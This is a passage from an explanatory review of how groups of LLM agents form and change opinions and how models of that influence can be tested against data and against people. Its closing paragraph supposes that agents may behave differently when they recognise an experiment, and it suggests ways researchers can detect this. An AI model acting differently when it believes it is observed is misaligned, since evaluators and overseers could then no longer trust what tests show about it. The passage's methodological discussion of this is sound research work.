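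However, the figures for identical agents are averages over three LLMs, so a mixed group could score higher just by including the best one. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), most mixed groups fall between the best and worst single-LLM groups. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 LLMs was 84.3 per cent accurate, while the best LLM alone reached 90.5. Mixing LLMs is therefore most useful for avoiding a poor choice when a developer can't tell which one is best.

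Discussion has a clearer purpose when each agent knows something that the others don't. If all agents have the same evidence, talking can help them reason about it but can't add to it. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested groups on 65 tasks in which the evidence was divided among the agents. In one, agents choose where to evacuate a town's residents. The facts known to all of them make the correct destination look bad, and each agent also has one private fact, such as that a dam is about to release water.

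Groups of agents chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. The agents could use the private facts but often failed to mention them. People had similar trouble on three of the tasks, with 38.5 per cent correct after discussion and 60.4 per cent when they had all the facts.

Here, changing how the agents communicate was the right remedy. Li and colleagues asked each agent to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason the leading option might be wrong. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7 to 80.0 per cent. If one agent can read all the evidence, though, it may be simpler to let it do so. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, one agent with all the evidence was right 92.5 per cent of the time. Five agents that each had part of it were right 18.2 per cent of the time after debate, which is worse than guessing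 among the four options.

Differing opinions are more valuable when answers can be checked, because a correct minority can win without persuading anyone. At least one of the 15 LLMs was right on 98.4 per cent of the Colombian law questions, so a reliable check could recover many answers that the vote missed. Programmers can often check code by running tests. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's small trial of this on 80 Python problems, debate with tests scored 8.7 percentage points higher than a version in which agents received irrelevant messages, but the interval ran from −1.3 to +18.8, so it is unclear whether the agents' discussion helped.

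## How can a model of an agent group be tested?

A developer needs to know why the agents agree to decide whether to change who reads whom or change the LLM. A model can fit the agents' past opinions well and still be wrong about why they agree. The sociologist Michael Mäs, a co-author of the Groningen experiments, has listed five obstacles to validating models of social influence: obscure concepts, hidden variables, unclear time, several processes running at once, and dependence on context. Only some of these obstacles are smaller when the agents are LLMs.

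### Five obstacles

Unclear concepts are as much of a problem in models of agent groups as in models of human groups. An agent's "opinion" could mean the view in its latest post, its answer to a private survey, or the probability it gives to each possible answer, and these may differ.

Hidden variables are less of a problem with LLM agents than with people, because researchers can read an agent's whole prompt but can't see a person's memories or private doubts. They can also copy the agent and question the copy without disturbing the original. Still, some of what influences the agent is in the LLM's parameters rather than in its prompt. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) infers an "anchor" for each agent from how its opinions change, and finds that in some LLM families the anchor differs from the agent's initial opinion. Friedkin and Johnsen's rule keeps every opinion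 within the range of the group's initial opinions, but in those families the agents' belief in the correct answer moved outside that range.

Time steps are easier to define in the laboratory, where the researcher decides what a round is, but the choice of step can still mislead. The agents in Probine and colleagues' discussions posted at random moments, and the researchers then divided the record into equal steps. The weight an agent appears to give its own last opinion depends on the length of those steps. An agent that keeps 67 per cent of its distance from its resting point over one step keeps 45 per cent over two, so doubling the step makes the same agent look much less attached to its opinion.

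Parallel processes are easier to separate, because a researcher can keep the news out of an LLM group and switch off other processes one at a time. But the no-discussion control that Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues used switched off two at once, since agents could neither read nor write statements. If arguing its own case changes an agent's opinion, that change would look like an effect of discussion. A third condition, in which agents write statements that nobody else reads, would separate the effect of writing from the effect of reading.

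Dependence on context is probably worse for AI agents than for people. GPT-4.1's agents became less divided in an ordinary discussion of car subsidies. But when Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues sorted them into labelled groups and told them what each group thought, the spread of their opinions rose from 0.47 to 0.58. The same labels didn't make agents running on any of the other five LLMs more divided. People also react differently to group labels in different settings, but LLMs are also replaced by new versions every few months. However, trying another LLM, topic or prompt costs far less than recruiting another sample of people.

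### Measuring opinions without the model

A test should start from a written claim that could turn out to be false, such as "Friedkin and Johnsen's equation predicts the spread of opinion among 30 Llama agents after ten rounds better than any equation that ignores neighbours."

A test must measure opinions without assuming that the model is true. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues used a fixed survey and did not use the distance between two agents' opinions to decide who read whom, since that would have built bounded confidence into the data. They also checked that the answers were consistent. Agents that agreed with the statements in favour of subsidies nearly always disagreed with those against, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95.

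*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) asks agents for each opinion twice, once about a statement and once about its negation. Suppose an agent rates its agreement with "Gun laws should be stricter" at 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, and also gives the negation 0.6. Half the difference between the two scores (0) estimates the agent's opinion, and their average (0.6) estimates its tendency to agree with any statement.

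Scoring free text is riskier. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) describes three failed attempts to measure whether agents had picked up misinformation. A keyword search found no cases, although some posts closely paraphrased the false claim. A measure of similarity in meaning did not separate posts endorsing the claim from posts rebutting it. Two LLM judges gave the same label only 43.6 per cent of the time and disagreed about whether the treatments helped or hurt, so Usman and Williamson did not rank them.

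Results based on automatic scores can remain when people do the scoring, though. In the DEBATE study, Chuang and colleagues had people label the opinions in 20 of the groups, and the LLM twins' private opinions still converged three times as much as the participants' did.

### A trial on artificial data

Researchers should fit a model to artificial discussions with known settings before fitting it to real ones. Moor-Smith and Carpentras did this before their survey test. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also report that their method recovered the right equations and parameters from artificial data.

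The artificial data should include measurement errors as large as the real ones, because such errors can look like social influence. Suppose that agents never change their minds, their true opinions have a variance of 0.20, and each score has an independent error with a variance of 0.05. An agent with an unusually high score has probably had a lucky error, so its next score will tend to be closer to the group's average. The best-fitting version of DeGroot's rule gives the agent's own last score a weight of

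$$\frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.05} = 0.8$$

and the group's average the remaining 0.2. The researcher would conclude that agents move a fifth of the way towards the others in every round, although nobody has moved at all. A trial run with the true influence set to zero would expose the problem.

### Choosing a null model

A null model is only useful if it leaves out the process that the researcher wants to test. These three leave out different things:

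| Null model | What it leaves out | What beating it would show |
|---|---|---|
| No change | All movement | Some of the movement is predictable |
| Drift without neighbours | Social influence | Knowing the other agents' opinions helps |
| Shuffled neighbours | Who reads whom | The network matters, not just the group's average |

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that researchers predict the final average opinion in groups they haven't used for fitting. The typical error is 0.20 for "no change", 0.06 for drift without neighbours, and 0.05 for a full model with both drift and influence. Moor-Smith and Carpentras's explained-variance formula then gives

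$$1 - \frac{0.05}{0.20} = 75\%, \qquad 1 - \frac{0.05}{0.06} \approx 17\%$$

The full model's error is 75 per cent lower than that of a "no change" prediction, but only 17 per cent lower than that of drift alone. Drift accounts for 0.14 of the total 0.15 reduction in error. Most of the model's success therefore comes from drift rather than social effects, which the 75 per cent figure alone does not show.

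However, the 17 per cent doesn't measure how strongly agents influence each other. If a model with influence but no drift had an error of 0.07, either process alone would predict almost as well as both together, and the researcher would need an experiment to find out which was at work. The researcher should also run the same group several times from the same start to find out how small the error could be. If single runs typically end 0.05 away from their average, the full model is already about as good as any model can be.

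The result of a test also depends on which feature of the group the researcher scores. Probine and colleagues had Gemma 3 agents discuss gun control. Adding neighbours' influence to an equation with only bias and starting opinions reduced the error in the mean by 4 per cent, but increased the error in the variance by 4 per cent and the Wasserstein distance by 1 per cent. A researcher who scored only the mean would have concluded that including social influence slightly improved the model.

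All such comparisons need data that were not used to fit the model. Larooij and Törnberg quote John von Neumann's remark that "with four parameters I can fit an elephant", meaning that a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any data.

### Predicting new groups

The easiest test on new data is to predict the later rounds of a discussion from the earlier ones. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) did this with Friedkin and Johnsen's equation and reported an $R^2$ between 0.77 and 0.97 for most LLM families. But $R^2$ normally measures the improvement over predicting the overall average, not over predicting no change. If agents disagree widely and have stopped changing their opinions, repeating each agent's last opinion also gives a high $R^2$.

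New starting opinions make the test harder, and new networks, topics and LLMs make it harder still. The model should also run from the starting opinions alone, without corrections along the way. For GPT-4.1 agents discussing car subsidies, the best equation of Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues had a typical error of 0.09 when it received the true opinions before each round. When it received only the starting opinions, the error was 0.20, not far below the 0.26 from assuming that opinions don't change.

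Models with a bias term are especially hard to test on a new topic, because the stance that attracts the agents changes with the topic. For Llama 3.1, Probine's fitted $b$ was 0.60 on vaccines and 0.85 on gun control. A researcher who refits $b$ to the new discussions hasn't predicted them. It would be fairer to run each agent alone on the new topic, estimate $b$ from those runs, and then predict what a group will do.

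### Predicting an intervention

The most convincing test is to predict what a change to the group will do and then make the change. Probine's fitted values for gun control imply such a prediction. Suppose a group starts with a neutral average opinion, and a researcher adds agents that always argue for −1 and write a fifth of what each of the other agents reads. The equation implies that the other agents' final average would drop from 0.40 to about 0.23 if they run on Gemma 3, but by less than 0.01 if they run on Llama 3.1. If the Llama agents moved as much as the Gemma agents, the fitted weights would be wrong or would not apply outside the original setting.

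Usman and Williamson tested an intervention, a campaign run from either one account or four, using seven small open LLMs in groups of 12 agents that posted, voted on posts and revised their opinions over six rounds. Campaigns with more accounts usually also produce more messages, which makes it hard to tell whether the number of accounts itself makes them more persuasive. To separate the two, the experiment showed every agent exactly one campaign post per round after the opening round, regardless of the number of accounts. The campaign argued for a proposal in half of the runs and against it in the other half.

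Usman and Williamson set their criteria for success in advance. Four accounts had to move opinion further than one overall, in at least three of the four main LLMs, and in at least two-thirds of the topics. On a scale from −3 to 3, four accounts moved opinion 0.057 points further than one, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.009 to 0.125. The effect was positive in three LLMs but in only two of the four topics, so the prediction failed. In three larger LLMs, the estimate was slightly negative. Usman and Williamson reported these results separately from an earlier exploratory stage that had suggested the hypothesis. They also point out that the four accounts worded the argument differently, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of accounts.

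Another good feature of the experiment is that its analysis compared whole runs, in 112 matched sets. Posts within a run affect each other, so treating each of the more than 35,000 posts as independent would have made the results look far more certain than they were.

### Scoring a model that includes chance

Some models give several possible outcomes, and Moor-Smith and Carpentras admit that their score treats such models unfairly. Weather forecasters avoid this with the continuous ranked probability score:

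$$S = E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,E|X - X'|$$

Here $y$ is what happened, $X$ and $X'$ are two independent runs of the model, and $E$ is the average over many runs. Lower scores are better. The second term lowers the score as the runs differ more from each other, because that spread represents the model's uncertainty.

Suppose a group always ends up unanimous, at 0.8 or −0.8 with equal chance. A model that gives exactly these odds is on average 0.8 away from the result, and its own runs are on average 0.8 apart. Its score is the first number minus half the second, or 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. A model that always predicts 0, where the group never ends up, is also 0.8 away, but its runs are all the same, so it scores 0.8. The two models would tie if they were judged only by their average distance from the result.

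This score applies to one number per group, such as the mean. Researchers can score the spread in the same way, or use the Wasserstein distance to compare all the opinions at once. LLM groups suit this kind of test because researchers can restart them repeatedly to see how often each outcome occurs.

### Transition tables

A coarser test is whether a model produces the right kind of change. Devia and Giordano (2022), in *A framework to analyze opinion formation models*, assign a population's distribution of opinions to one of five categories. They divide the opinion scale into ten equal parts and ignore any part with less than 12 per cent of the people.

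- Perfect consensus: more than half the people are in one part.
- Consensus: more than half are in a single group no more than three parts wide.
- Polarization: two such groups, at least three parts apart, together contain more than half.
- Clustering: there are two or more such groups, but the distribution doesn't count as polarized.
- Dissensus: anything else.

A transition table then counts how many populations moved from each category to each other one. Devia and Giordano explain the method with 500 people's answers to four survey questions, and predictions from a bounded-confidence model with a threshold of 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1:

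| Start | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect consensus | Perfect consensus | Clustering |
| Perfect consensus | Perfect consensus | Polarization |
| Polarization | Perfect consensus | Polarization |
| Clustering | Clustering | Dissensus |

The model got all four wrong, whereas predicting no change would have got one right. The full analysis covered 30 questions from the World Values Survey in 25 countries, which gave 675 distributions of opinion in each of three waves about five years apart. About 45 per cent of the distributions changed category between waves, with moves from every category to almost every other. DeGroot's model predicted consensus nearly everywhere. The bounded-confidence model predicted perfect consensus every time with a threshold of 0.7, and no change of category with a threshold of 0.1.

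These tables are useful for finding what a model can't do, but less useful for measuring its accuracy, because a model can produce the right number of each kind of move while assigning them to the wrong questions. Some of the moves in the real data may also be sampling noise. If 51 per cent of a country holds the same view, a random sample of 1,000 will put the figure below half about a quarter of the time, and the country will seem to have lost its perfect consensus.

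With LLM agents, researchers could run the same starting group a hundred times and estimate the probability of each move. But they would need larger groups or different cut-offs. In a group of ten, one agent is 10 per cent of the population, so the method would leave out any agent that was alone in its part of the scale.

### Giving people and agents the same messages

Testing LLM agents as stand-ins for people requires a paired design, in which people and agents start from the same opinions and receive the same messages. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* comes close to this. It builds on an earlier study in which 341 people rated how far they believed statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw other people's ratings and reasons, and could then revise their own ratings. In the later study, each person had an LLM twin with the same demographic details and personality scores,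 which rated the same statement and then saw the same responses from others.

The researchers measured influence by correlating the change in a rating with its initial distance from the average of the others. The correlation was 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 LLMs, reaching 0.55, and about zero for the other. They concluded that LLMs conform more than people.

That may be right, but random errors in people's first answers can look like influence, as in the first Groningen experiment. Suppose that people's true views have a variance of 1, the averages they see have a variance of 0.25, and every answer has a random error with a variance of 0.25. The correlation is then 0.29 even if nobody influences anybody. A correlation also doesn't measure how far people move. Each twin started from its own rating, not the person's, so a twin and its person could see the same responses but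 disagree with them by different amounts.

A better experiment would give each twin the person's actual first rating and randomly assign each pair to see mostly high or mostly low ratings from others. Influence is then

$$\frac{\text{final rating after high} - \text{final rating after low}}{\text{average rating shown in high} - \text{average rating shown in low}}$$

where both final ratings are averages over many people or many twins. If the ratings shown average 3 and 1, and people finish at 2.1 and 1.9, their influence score is 0.1. If the twins finish at 2.9 and 2.1, theirs is 0.4. Drift and random errors affect both conditions equally, so they cancel out on average. Randomisation also removes the confounding that made the obesity studies so hard to interpret.

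An experiment with only two conditions can't reveal a threshold, so the researchers should vary the messages in smaller steps, as Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did with peer pressure on LLMs. Repeating the same steps with people would show whether people and LLMs respond gradually or suddenly.

People and twins must also receive the same information about who wrote the messages. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), larger groups had more influence on LLMs, but the group's label, such as "experts" or "friends", mattered more. If people think they are reading neighbours' opinions while the twins think they are reading other AI systems' output, a difference in influence could come from the labels.

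A control group that sees no opinions, or only fixed text, would show how much people and agents change without a discussion. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, people who debated a standard chatbot changed their opinions by 0.12 points more than a control group that only read statements, with a standard error of 0.17. The effect could therefore be zero or several times larger than the estimate, so even a well-designed comparison needs enough people.

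### Do the models fit agents or people better?

Equal influence scores would support using LLM agents as stand-ins for people, at least for that kind of exposure, but they wouldn't show that any particular opinion-dynamics model is right. To show that, researchers would have to fit the same model separately to groups of people and groups of agents, then predict how new groups of each kind behave.

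Comparing the raw errors would be misleading, because copies of one LLM may simply be more predictable than people. A fairer measure is how much of the possible improvement comes from adding social influence:

$$\frac{\text{error without influence} - \text{error with influence}}{\text{error without influence} - \text{smallest possible error}}$$

People can't repeat a discussion as if it had never happened, but researchers can estimate the smallest possible error for them from many groups with the same starting opinions. In an invented example, the error for agents is 0.06 when the model leaves out influence and 0.05 when it includes it, and the smallest possible error is 0.04. For people, the same three errors are 0.12, 0.09 and 0.08. The agents are easier to predict, but including influence achieves only half of the possible improvement for them, compared with three-quarters for people.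 The model's account of influence is therefore more valid for people.

The models would be more valid for agents than for people if this share were consistently higher for agents, across several LLMs and topics, and if the models also predicted the effects of interventions on agents better. They would be less valid for agents if adding neighbours' opinions to drift improved predictions for people but not for agents. A mixed result is quite likely because LLMs differ so much, and the conclusion should then name the LLMs and topics for which the model works.

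### Cost, new versions and what the LLM already knows

Running the agents in such an experiment can be cheap. Each discussion among 30 small LLM agents took Probine and colleagues 30 to 40 minutes, and they estimate that all 288 discussions in their main experiment took about 192 hours on a computer with one consumer graphics card. Recruiting people costs far more. If the final average varies between groups with a standard deviation of 0.2, an experiment needs about 64 groups per condition to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between two conditions. With four people per group, a single comparison on one topic needs 512 people.

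New LLM versions limit how long the results remain useful. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues recorded the version and date of each LLM they used, but warn that even these fixed versions can change. Researchers can keep a copy of an open LLM. With a commercial one, they can repeat a small set of standard discussions after each update and refit the group model if the results differ.

Training data are mainly a problem when LLM agents stand in for people. To rule out memorized results, researchers should use human data that were collected after the LLM's training ended or haven't been published. An LLM's knowledge can also make the agents behave less like people. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* used statements of which two-thirds were false, and suggests that some LLMs may have rated these lower because they recognised them as false. If the claim is only about how LLM agents behave,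 it doesn't matter whether they learned to form echo chambers from sociology papers, as long as they also form them in actual use.

LLM agents may also behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested, as people do when they know someone is watching. An agent that answers the same six survey questions after each of 20 rounds has good reason to suspect an experiment. Researchers can survey copies of the agents instead, so the agents in the discussion never see the questions. They can also compare the experiment with records of the same agents doing ordinary work. If a model predicts the experimental groups well but the working groups badly, it may describe only how the agents behave when tested.
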